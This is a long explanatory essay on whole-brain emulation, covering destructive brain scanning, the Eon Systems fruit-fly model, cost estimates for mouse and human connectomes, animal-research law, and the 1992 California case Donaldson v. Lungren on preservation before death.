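# Where the first human brain emulations could lawfully be made, and how such places could be governed

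## What a brain emulation is and where the law decides whether one can be made

A whole-brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the causal workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Making one means imaging a brain in extreme detail, working out from the images how its cells connect and signal, and running the result as software. Science fiction usually calls this mind uploading. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that human emulation is probably a few decades away.

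Speculation about brain emulation goes back at least to 1929, when the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined artificial material slowly taking over the functions of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the idea into a technical programme. Their roadmap came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007, and it split the problem into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and simulating the model. The workshop left ethics and social consequences for later meetings. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, surveyed the field again and also set the social questions aside. This is a reasonable division of labour among engineers, but it omits part of what determines whether a human emulation is feasible. Any scanning method now in sight destroys the brain, so somebody has to die lawfully before most of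 the engineering can start.

### Emulation, simulation and the chatbot

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations. They use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results and "emulation" for one that matches the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a formal definition. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes with its inputs I by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the system produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A brain emulation probably cannot meet this standard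 strictly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference grows until the model no longer behaves like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does only what the original might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation with a chatbot trained on somebody's diary, which fails both versions. The chatbot learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. More text does not fix this, because even a recording of everything a person sees and does over a lifetime would hold too little information to specify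 the connections in their brain. Sandberg and Bostrom put such a recording at under 2×10¹⁴ bits. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and each has a strength and a place among some 10²² possible connections.

People also confuse emulations with generic brain simulations. Researchers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large computers, but with simplified cells and without a real person's wiring, so these simulations don't reproduce any particular person's brain. The roadmap ranks a "species generic" emulation, which would show the full range of human behaviour, below an "individual" one, which would keep most of the memories and skills of the person scanned. The levels above both concern whether the program is conscious and whether it is the same person as the donor (the person whose brain is preserved or scanned).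 Sandberg and Bostrom mostly left those questions alone, and calling a program an emulation doesn't answer them.

The three raise very different legal issues. A chatbot needs only texts, so the obvious disputes are over privacy and copyright. A generic model could use tissue from many donors. An individual emulation needs one named person's entire brain, so it involves the law of death.

### Why the scan destroys the brain

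The thinnest nerve fibres, and the necks of the spines on which many synapses sit, are about 50 nanometres wide or less, under a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Most participants in the 2007 workshop thought a scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

No instrument can image a brain in enough detail through a living skull. Sandberg and Bostrom considered magnetic resonance imaging the best candidate, but the random motion of water in tissue limits it to details of about 7.7 micrometres, which is about 150 times too coarse. X-rays intense enough to show 50-nanometre detail kill cells. A living brain also moves. In cats, the pulse alone shifts it by 110 to 266 micrometres, thousands of times the width of the fibres a scan must show.

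Researchers use destructive scanning, in which they fix the brain and then slice or otherwise consume it as they image it, so the original does not survive. Fixation locks tissue in place with chemicals such as glutaraldehyde, which preserves structure and ends all biological function. In an organ as large as a human brain, the fixative has to reach every region fast, so researchers pump it through the blood vessels, a method called perfusion. Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, called perfusion with glutaraldehyde the best method known for keeping the brain's information, and dismissed the hope of ever reviving the tissue.

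Technicians then remove the brain, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each one with an electron microscope. The main alternative, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until single synapses are visible under a light microscope. It also keeps molecular labels that electron microscopes mostly miss. Software traces each cell from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Researchers have so far imaged about one cubic millimetre of human brain at this resolution.

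To turn a connectome into an emulation, modellers still have to work out how strongly each connection acts and how each cell responds. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng points out that biologists know the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on long-term preservation, records a related complaint that the electron-microscope scans described in an influential 2010 proposal by Hayworth would contain no molecular information.

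Scanning a fixed brain can produce an emulation only if the brain's physical structure holds everything the emulation needs, because fixation stops every electrical signal. Sandberg and Bostrom rated it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need the brain's momentary activity, but said that most proposed scanning methods would be useless if it did. They also considered replacing a living brain bit by bit with artificial parts, which would avoid a single moment of destruction. They did not expect gradual replacement to come first, because anyone with the technology for it could already scan a brain by taking it apart.

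### From donor to running program

A human emulation would need eight steps, each with its own legal problem.

| Step | What has to happen | The legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a donor | A competent adult agrees to preservation, scanning and life as software | Can anyone validly consent to an outcome that nobody can yet describe? |
| Reach legal death | A clinician declares the donor dead | If someone hastened the death, was that lawful help or homicide? |
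| Fix the brain | A team perfuses the brain with fixative within minutes | How soon after the declaration may work on the body begin? |
| Store it | An organisation keeps the brain, perhaps for decades | Who has custody of the remains if relatives object or the organisation fails? |
| Scan it | A laboratory images the brain and uses it up | Who may order the destruction of the remains, and who controls the data? |
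| Build the model | Engineers trace the cells and set the parameters | How accurate must the model be before anyone may run it? |
| Run it | An operator starts the program | Is the running program a person, a piece of property or something else? |
| Use it | The emulation works, or its holder copies, pauses or sells it | Who may own an emulation, and who is entitled to what it earns? |

The second and third steps conflict. Legal death is the point at which a clinician may declare a person dead, and from then on the law of human remains applies instead of the law of homicide. *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* (Mullock and Romanis, 2023) examines the rules of England and Wales for cryonics, the freezing of bodies or heads in the hope of later revival. A team that starts before legal death risks a charge of homicide, but tissue begins to decompose as soon as the person dies. Alcor,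 an American cryonics organisation, advises starting within 15 minutes after the heart stops, and ideally within one or two. Its teams stand by for about a week before an expected death. Assisted dying (lawful medical help to die) is therefore important to this subject, because knowing the date of death in advance would remove most of the difficulty.

Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, an article on Sandberg's later work, describes making a human emulation as equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. That description fits a donor who is alive when the procedure begins. If a clinician has already declared the donor dead, the scan destroys a body part but does not legally kill anyone. The physical procedure might be the same in both cases except for a few minutes' difference in timing.

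Cryonics organisations reject the premise and call the people they store patients. Mullock and Romanis answer that this makes no legal difference, because saving the deceased is impossible now and for the foreseeable future. Their answer seems right today, but it depends on the limits of current technology, and a working emulation would make it harder to defend.

Some of the work may also happen while the donor is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues want recordings of living brain activity, both to set the model's parameters and to check the finished model against the original brain. A donor who provided detailed recordings would probably need electrodes in the brain, and would first be a research patient, under different consent rules.

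In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) point out that tracing software can miss synapses, which could show up as amnesia in an emulation. More computing time reduces the errors, with diminishing returns. They expect providers to sell versions of differing quality at differing prices, and they want legal standards with a minimum set of tests.

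### Permission, prohibition and silence

A law can permit a step, forbid it or not address it. Assisted-dying statutes permit a doctor to help certain patients die. Homicide law generally forbids pumping fixative into someone who is still alive, even with that person's written consent. The law does not address most of the other steps, because legislators wrote the relevant provisions with burials, transplants and ordinary software in mind.

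In England, where the law is silent on cryonics, Mullock and Romanis found nothing to prevent a person from choosing preservation after death, but "somewhat of a legal vacuum" around the disputes that could follow. A hospital has no duty to let the preservation team in. In 2016 a 14-year-old girl with terminal cancer won a court order that allowed her preservation against her father's wishes. Her hospital cooperated, but the way volunteers handled her body caused its staff real concern. The judge concluded that cryonics needed proper regulation.

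The absence of a specific law matters more here than either permission or prohibition. Private people may usually do what no law forbids, but older and more general laws still apply, and a prosecutor or judge may decide which ones only after the procedure. Nobody can reverse a fixation if a court then takes the stricter view. Hospitals, insurers and investors therefore have good reason to avoid the procedure, even where it would turn out to be lawful.

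Once an emulation exists, the lack of law on its status works to its disadvantage. *The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013) identified that status as the main legal issue. If no statute or court treats a program as a person, ordinary software law applies. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) illustrated what that could mean with the television comedy *Upload*, in which a company can edit, slow down or delete the dead according to their membership plan and payments. Copying would also create a party who can be in two places at once, which no existing body of law has had to deal with. Sandberg asked in the Live Science article whether a contract binds both copies of a person who signed it, how to allocate votes when copies are easy to make, and whether each copy is responsible for what the original did.

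### Different steps in different countries

The donor's death, the brain scan and the running of the emulation can each happen in a different place. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers can section and image fixed tissue over arbitrarily long periods, since they have no living organism to maintain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum analysis, estimates that preparing, slicing and scanning one human brain would take months, so it could not be done at the bedside. Cryonics UK, a British group, already starts preservation at the place of death and arranges transport to the organisation that will store the body, often in the United States. Scan data would cross borders far more easily than a body.

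Death and fixation must happen in the same place because they are only minutes apart, so one jurisdiction must both allow the death and tolerate the fixation. Every later step can move to a permissive jurisdiction, meaning a country, state or zone that allows a step which others forbid or leave unclear. A government that bans scanning at home therefore does little to prevent scanning if it lets preserved brains leave.

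The steps can also be far apart in time. If the Allen Institute's estimate is about right, a donor who dies in 2026 will die under today's law, but the scan and the running program will fall under laws that nobody has written yet, so consent given now has to cover both the scan and the program.

No human brain has been emulated yet, so the evidence comes from cases that each bear on one part of the process. Animal experiments show what a scan can recover. A Californian asked a court for permission to be preserved while still alive, and a firm in Oregon wants to preserve brains after assisted deaths. Surgeons already remove organs minutes after such deaths. Courts have ruled on who controls human remains, and some American states have passed laws that deny personhood to AI. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out how a firm might pay for the first emulations and profit from them, and several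 medical procedures have moved to places with looser rules. The laws and rulings are on record, but how a court would apply them to an emulation is a guess.

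## From the fruit fly to the human brain: what can be scanned now

The adult fruit fly is the most complex animal whose entire brain anyone has mapped. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of one female fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), an essay about later work based on the map, gives its size as 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections. Destructive scanning therefore works on a whole brain about the size of a poppy seed, but a human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons.

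### A fly brain in a simulated body

Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the map into a working model in the same year. They represented each neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, a standard simplification with one main variable, the voltage V across the cell's membrane. V drifts back towards a resting value and rises or falls with the input I:

τ dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + I(t)

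The constant τ sets the speed of the drift. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, resets, and sends a pulse to every neuron it connects to. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of the pulse. Whether the pulse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends on the sending neuron's chemical transmitter, which software inferred from the images. The model ignores differences in cell shape and nearly all the brain's chemistry.

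*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes the main test, in which the researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread through the network. The resulting firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and of grooming, which is impressive for a model with so little biology. However, the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with the feeding response.

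On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) that the company had used Shiu's model to control a simulated body, with "91% behavior accuracy". The accompanying video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, explains the mechanism. Eon, whose team included Shiu, joined the brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The combined program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds:

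1. Events in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers that other researchers' methods had already trained to imitate real flies move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

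A fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Eon used a few, and its engineers manually set how strongly each one affected the movement. The company described the visual activity in the video as "somewhat decorative", because it barely influenced what the fly did.

### Was it an upload?

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the simulated body could already walk and groom without the connectome. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, to turn a command into coordinated steps. Eon simulated none of them. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could have replaced the entire connectome and produced much the same video, so the video cannot show whether the connectome did anything interesting.

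The model also cannot learn. Eon acknowledged that plasticity, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the work does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour. Its technical account doesn't repeat the 91% figure or explain how it was measured. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a repost of Eon's announcement, gives 95% for the earlier model, which had no body, but neither figure is very informative without a definition.

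Some of the criticism came from Eon's own advisers. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, the brain-preservation researcher, who had privately urged the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. Andregg answered that uploading comes in degrees. The essay counters that, by this standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, and so is any model that uses anatomical wiring.

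Aurelia Song, who helped found Eon and still advises it, took a middle position in an online discussion. She called the fly a "partial upload" in which the brain steers the body roughly as a player steers a video game character. The brain model, a scanned connectome with very crude neurons, produced something resembling fly behaviour, and she counted this as weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate. If it had not, she would have suspected that the scan was missing important chemical information.

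"Weak" seems the right word. Song also runs Nectome, a company that preserves brains with chemical fixatives, so she has a stake in structure being sufficient. Every fly feeds and grooms, whereas a human donor would care about what only that donor had learned. Nobody has run a much better test, which would be to train a living fly to do something unusual, scan its brain, and see whether the program does the same thing.

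The field's own definitions don't quite settle the argument. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) requires an emulation to include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, at least simple point-like neurons, and timing fine enough for individual spikes. It does not require learning. Eon's fly comes close on most counts, though it distinguishes little more than excitatory from inhibitory cells. The report treats an emulation's faithfulness as a separate question. Shiu co-wrote the report and, as it discloses, owns shares in Eon.

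Newer maps fill one of the gaps. Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google and partners. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* confirms that the map includes the same animal's nerve cord, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) puts the total at 166,700 neurons. A future model could therefore compute the steps itself. Another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, follows the connections out into the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, local circuits run much of the behaviour that people had attributed to central control. If something similar holds in people, scanning only the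 brain would miss part of what controls their behaviour.

### Why the models are short of data

Computing power is not the main obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai used 14,000 graphics processors to run a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity, running 120 times slower than a real brain. But they had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has.

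Zanichelli and colleagues argue that data are the main constraint, and that recordings of living brains are the scarcest kind. Researchers have never recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts reach about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, mostly too slowly to detect individual spikes. Even a perfect recording would leave some doubt about a model's parameters, because different settings can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off and watch what changes.

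Datasets that combine neural activity and wiring from the same animal are rarer still. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish during behavioural tasks, then scanned its brain. The work had cost over $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the connectome to be finished in 2026.

Nobody expects to record every neuron in a mammal soon. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn the rules that link structure to function in small animals and apply them to larger brains, which researchers can scan but not fully record. A human emulation would depend on this approach working, because researchers would get the wiring from the donor's fixed brain but rely on animals for much of their knowledge of how such wiring behaves.

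The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a Stanford plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, amid doubts about its feasibility. If the model learns only to predict recordings, it will be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and making it won't require anyone to die.

### What a mouse brain would cost

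The next big target is the mouse, whose brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, about 2–3% of the brain. Other mouse maps are coarser. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (Liu Xia, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a Swiss and American team combined 547 tracing experiments to divide the motor cortex into 16 subregions. The resulting map helps with the study of disease, but it shows regions and pathways, not every synapse.

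In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to produce a complete mouse connectome with electron microscopes. Schons gives the main figures, and *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds the cost of image processing.

| Stage | Wellcome's estimate |
|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million; 20 electron microscopes running for about five years |
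| Aligning images and tracing cells by software | About $400 million a year for two years |
| Proofreading by people | $7–21 billion |
| Raw data | About 500 petabytes |
| Whole project | Up to 17 years |

Proofreading dominates the cost because tracing software splits single neurons into pieces and fuses separate ones together. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years, which implies $70,000 to $210,000 per person per year. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to check, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more because it branches more and extends much further. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue – and into the rest of the brain* reports the longest brain cell yet measured in a mouse, and a mistake anywhere along such a cell can connect it to the wrong neurons.

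Three newer methods have changed these estimates. Expansion microscopy replaces electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, was trained on thousands of verified neurons to recognise what a plausible cell looks like, and Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. That would reduce Wellcome's figure to some 1,250 person-years. The third method, from Payne's American nonprofit E11 Bio, makes each neuron produce a combination of proteins that serves as a barcode and shows up as a colour under the microscope. With 18 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ or 262,144 combinations. Around 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each one, so E11 needs many more proteins to make the barcodes unique.

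Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough for a mouse brain. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, suggest closer to $30 million. Payne has an obvious interest in the lower forecast, and no laboratory has yet shown these methods working together on a whole mouse brain. But even Schons's more cautious figure is well under 2% of the cost Wellcome expected.

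Some of the savings might not carry over to people. Barcoding alters living cells so that they make the proteins. In a human, that would mean gene therapy throughout the brain before death, with no medical benefit to the patient, and it would be hard to persuade an ethics committee to approve it. PATHFINDER and tissue expansion avoid this problem because they work on dead brains.

### Scaling up one cubic millimetre of human cortex

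The best human scan so far is H01, which covers about one cubic millimetre of brain tissue and was published in full by researchers at Harvard and Google in 2024. Surgeons had removed the tissue from the temporal lobe of a woman with epilepsy to reach diseased tissue underneath. The images take up 1.4 petabytes. Software found around 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully proofread 104 by the time Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report.

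*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the volume of a mouse brain at about 500 cubic millimetres and that of a human brain at about 1,200,000. Figures for H01 can then be scaled up by multiplication. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a proofreading time of 3.5 hours per neuron, which is what experts spent on H01.

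| | H01 | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1,200,000 mm³ |
| Neurons | 16,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Images at H01's data density | 1.4 petabytes | 0.7 exabytes | 1.7 zettabytes |
| Proofreading at 3.5 hours a neuron | 56,000 hours | 245 million hours | 300 billion hours |

A zettabyte is a million petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2–2.8 zettabytes for a human brain in the full text of their report and half that in the web edition, so 1.7 zettabytes is roughly consistent with their estimates. The best compression methods they cite shrink the images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the total to about 13 exabytes.

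In the table, proofreading comes to about 120,000 working years for a mouse brain, close to Wellcome's independent estimate, and 150 million for a human brain. PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving would reduce the human figure to just under two million, which is still impossible without further automation. The true figure is probably higher, because most neurons in H01 run off the edge of the sample, where the proofreaders could stop.

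Imaging is physical work, so software can't reduce it in the same way. The forum analysis estimates, very roughly, that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Expansion microscopy with today's ordinary instruments would take 900,000 microscope-years. Existing faster optics would reduce this to about 16,000 microscope-years and perhaps $4 billion, if someone could make them sharp enough. To finish in a year, a laboratory would need 16,000 microscopes and one to two thousand people preparing tissue.

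Schons' estimates vary just as widely. By simple extrapolation from the mouse, he gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome, yet he guesses that a whole emulation will cost tens of billions by the late 2040s, a date he says could be off by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, so much of the tissue for it could come from surgery and ordinary body donation.

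The legal basis for H01 does not extend to emulating an individual. H01's tissue was a by-product of an operation the patient had for her own benefit. In the United States, federal rules on human research generally do not treat work on leftover surgical tissue as research on a person, so long as the scientists cannot identify the patient. But no patient could survive the removal of their whole brain, and the donor could not be anonymous because the purpose of the scan would be to reproduce that particular person.

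### What the wiring leaves out

Electron microscopes miss molecular detail, including which receptors a synapse contains and which ion channels lie in the membrane nearby. These receptors and channels help determine how strongly a cell responds. Zanichelli and colleagues also list direct electrical junctions between neurons, signalling chemicals that act over long distances, and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) among the features whose importance nobody yet knows. Expansion microscopy can label about four to six kinds of molecule per round of staining, and up to 20 over several rounds.

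The rules of learning may be the most serious omission. The forum analysis distinguishes between how a neuron responds over milliseconds, which biologists understand fairly well, and how its connections change over hours and days. Nobody can scan the same synapse both before and after it changes. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but would form no lasting memories. One with slightly wrong learning rules might be recognisable but altered in mood and personality, like a person on strong long-term medication.

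This gives donors a reason to delay scanning. If a laboratory discovers after the scan that it needed one more molecular label, it has no tissue left to stain. A preserved brain can be stored until research on mice or monkeys has shown what to look for.

### Animal law and the route through primates

Researchers will want to scan many animals, probably including monkeys, before they risk a human brain. Fruit flies raise no legal difficulty, since the main animal-research laws don't cover insects. The rules are stricter for animals closer to humans, and they differ between the places where the work is most likely to happen.

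| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Directive 2010/63/EU | Animal Welfare Act, and conditions on federal funding | National regulations of 1988, and ethics-review rules in force since December 2023 |
| Mice | The directive applies | The Act excludes mice bred for research; the funding conditions include them | The regulations apply |
| Monkeys | Researchers must have a listed purpose and show that no other species will do | An institution's own committee must approve | The institution needs a licence and an ethics review |
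| Great apes | A ban, with an emergency exception | No federal ban, but the National Institutes of Health ended support for invasive chimpanzee research in 2015 | No specific research ban |

The European rules are the strictest, but they don't prevent a monkey connectome, because basic research is one of the listed purposes. Killing an animal solely for its tissue also doesn't count as a "procedure" under the directive, so a laboratory that only wants a brain to scan has less to justify than one that first implants electrodes. This exclusion is of limited use for emulation, because the most valuable data combine a scan with months of recordings from the same living animal, and the recordings need full authorisation.

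There is some evidence that this climate already leads researchers to move abroad. In 2020 the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis, a leading figure in monkey research, announced he was leaving Tübingen in Germany for a new primate centre in Shanghai, after years of protests against his work. The pressure came more from campaigners and politics than from the text of the directive. China also stopped exporting laboratory monkeys in 2020, which made them scarcer and more expensive elsewhere and gave researchers another reason to move to China.

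The difference in rules has had little visible effect on scanning itself so far. Cortex Mag's *Cartographier le cerveau des animaux* describes a laboratory in Lyon that is mapping a primate's brain under the European rules. No one has a complete primate connectome at the level of synapses, and cost explains that better than law does. Once mapping a monkey brain at that level becomes affordable, I expect the difference in rules to matter more, especially for projects that need long recordings before the scan.

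### Who has the instruments

Wellcome expects only a handful of centres worldwide would image a whole mouse brain. Most of the experience is in the United States, at Janelia, Harvard, Google and the Allen Institute. The National Institutes of Health launched a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to prepare for a complete one by 2033. In Britain, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* records a 2024 award to a Cambridge laboratory for mapping complete vertebrate brains, up to the mouse and beyond. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is mapping the larval zebrafish with light and electron microscopes. Germany matters as a supplier, because Zeiss built the multi-beam electron microscope used to image H01.

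As long as electron microscopy remains the standard method, a human brain could be scanned only in a few well-regulated countries, whose governments could monitor the laboratories and control exports of the machines. Expansion microscopy would weaken that control. It uses fast light microscopes that cost roughly $175,000 to $250,000 each, while an electron microscope can cost as much as $10 million. According to the forum analysis, the light microscopes are also simple enough to build in the thousands. A company with a few billion dollars could then put its scanning centre in almost any country that would admit preserved brains.

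## Thomas Donaldson's request to be preserved before death, California 1992

Even if preserved brains can travel freely, the donor must first die lawfully. A Californian case seems to be the closest a court has come to ruling on preservation before death. Thomas Donaldson sued the state's attorney general, John Van de Kamp, in 1990. Daniel Lungren held the office by the time of the appeal, so the case has two names, *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp* and *Donaldson v. Lungren*.

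### What Donaldson asked for

Donaldson was a mathematician and software scientist who had signed up with the cryonics organisation Alcor. In 1988 doctors found a grade 2 astrocytoma, a malignant brain tumour they could not remove. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992), his doctors expected the tumour to put him in a persistent vegetative state and to kill him by August 1993. This was about the worst prognosis a cryonicist could have, because the tumour would destroy much of his brain before anyone could declare him dead. In *The Donaldson Case*, his lawyers Ashworth and Epstein argued that waiting for a "natural" death would make preservation "fruitless".

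Donaldson wanted the right to have Alcor freeze him if his tumour started growing again, but he did not want it done immediately. In *The Thomas Donaldson Case* (1990), he wrote that the tumour had been stable since 1988 and affected his coordination, not his thinking.

Donaldson and Carlos Mondragon, who ran Alcor, asked the courts to declare that Donaldson had a constitutional right to be preserved while still alive, with other people's help. They also sought orders to stop prosecutors from charging Mondragon and the preservation team, and to keep the county coroner from examining the body. As a fallback, Donaldson said he would take a lethal dose of drugs himself. Mondragon would advise and encourage him, so that the team could start as soon as he was legally dead.

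Donaldson's request about the coroner mattered because an autopsy could destroy the brain he wanted to save. In 1988 the Riverside County coroner had tried to obtain the preserved head of Dora Kent, another Alcor client, to find out whether she had been alive when the procedure began. The threat of prosecution was also real. Reason's *Cold Comfort* quotes the deputy attorney general on the case calling the plan "murder one".

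The trial judge was sympathetic, but said that ruling for Donaldson would take "a giant step" beyond existing case law. He dismissed the case without hearing evidence, so the appeal was about whether Donaldson's allegations, if true, gave him any legal claim.

### The Court of Appeal's reasoning

Donaldson relied on earlier rulings that let patients refuse life-sustaining treatment. In one, a 28-year-old quadriplegic woman had won the right to refuse tube feeding, though she might have lived another 15 to 20 years. Donaldson argued that a doctor who disconnects a machine causes a death just as surely as one who gives a drug, and that the legal distinction between the two is a pretense. His lawyer told the trial judge there was no logical difference between walking into the sea and sitting on the beach until the tide came in.

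The three appeal judges disagreed. In their view, life support postpones death, and stopping it lets the illness take its course. Donaldson had no treatment to stop, so "a third person will simply kill Donaldson". This distinction fits a dying patient on a ventilator better than a woman with 15 years to live, but American courts have kept to it ever since.

The judges conceded that Donaldson could take his own life, and that no state interest would suffer if he had a dignified death instead of a painful life. But they would not protect his helpers, because the state has to guard against people who push others into dying for their own reasons, and investigators can seldom be sure of a helper's motives. Donaldson compared his helpers to someone who takes a disabled voter to the polls. The judges answered that the state wants people to vote, but has good reason to make sure nobody talks them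 into suicide. They accepted that a court could devise a procedure to supervise his death, but declined to do so because he had no constitutional right to a "state-assisted death", and left the problem to the legislature.

The request about the coroner failed for a simpler reason. California law requires coroners to investigate suicides and homicides and lets them take custody of the body, and courts may not order officials to stop carrying out such a duty. So even an unassisted suicide would have left Donaldson's brain at risk.

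The full opinion, reprinted in Alcor's *Cryonics* (1992), also addresses Mondragon's free speech claim. Section 401 of the state's Penal Code makes it a felony to aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The penalty is 16 months to three years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000 (*Donorovich-Odonnell v. Harris*, 2015). Mondragon argued that the state could not punish him for encouraging a lawful act. The judges replied that earlier rulings had already limited section 401 to people who intend a particular suicide and take a direct part in it, so he could advocate suicide in general but could not help with Donaldson's.

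On 29 January 1992 the court upheld the dismissal. Alcor did not plan to appeal further because it could not afford to. Donaldson's cancer went into remission, and Alcor preserved him in 2006, after his legal death and 13 years after the date his doctors had predicted he would die. Any proposal to let people act early on a prognosis has to account for the possibility of such errors.

Later in 1992, other judges of the same court ruled on preservation after death. In *Alcor Life Extension Foundation, Inc. v. Mitchell* (Gates, 1992), the state health department argued that officials could not issue death certificates and permits for bodies that people had left to Alcor. The department lost, so preservation after a declaration of death remained available in California.

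### Consent is no defence to killing

No one doubted Donaldson's consent, but it did not help him. Consent makes surgery treatment rather than assault, but it generally does not excuse a killing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997) traces this principle through the common law and quotes a Victorian legal history's statement that a homicide victim's consent is "wholly immaterial" to the killer's guilt. Countries that allow clinician-administered dying have made conditional exceptions by statute.

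The charge also depends on who performs the fatal act. Someone who supplies a drug that a patient then swallows has at most assisted a suicide, while someone who injects the patient with it would normally be charged with murder. Perfusion with fixative would normally be murder too, because surgeons must open the donor's blood vessels and connect a pump. Having the donor press a switch might reduce the charge to assisting suicide, but that is still a felony in California, and the state's assisted-dying law makes an exception only for prescribed drugs.

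### Could the donor survive as the emulation?

A defence lawyer might argue that nobody died. Section 7180 of California's Health and Safety Code defines death as the "irreversible" end of either circulation and breathing or all brain function. *Premortem Cryopreservation Does Not Cause Death* (2017), a short legal blog post, points out that if doctors later revive a frozen patient, the loss of function was reversible and the patient was never dead. It criticises the courts for not examining this. They had little reason to, because Donaldson's complaint alleged that the procedure would end his functions irreversibly. He was claiming a right to die, which is hard to reconcile with arguing that he would not be dead.

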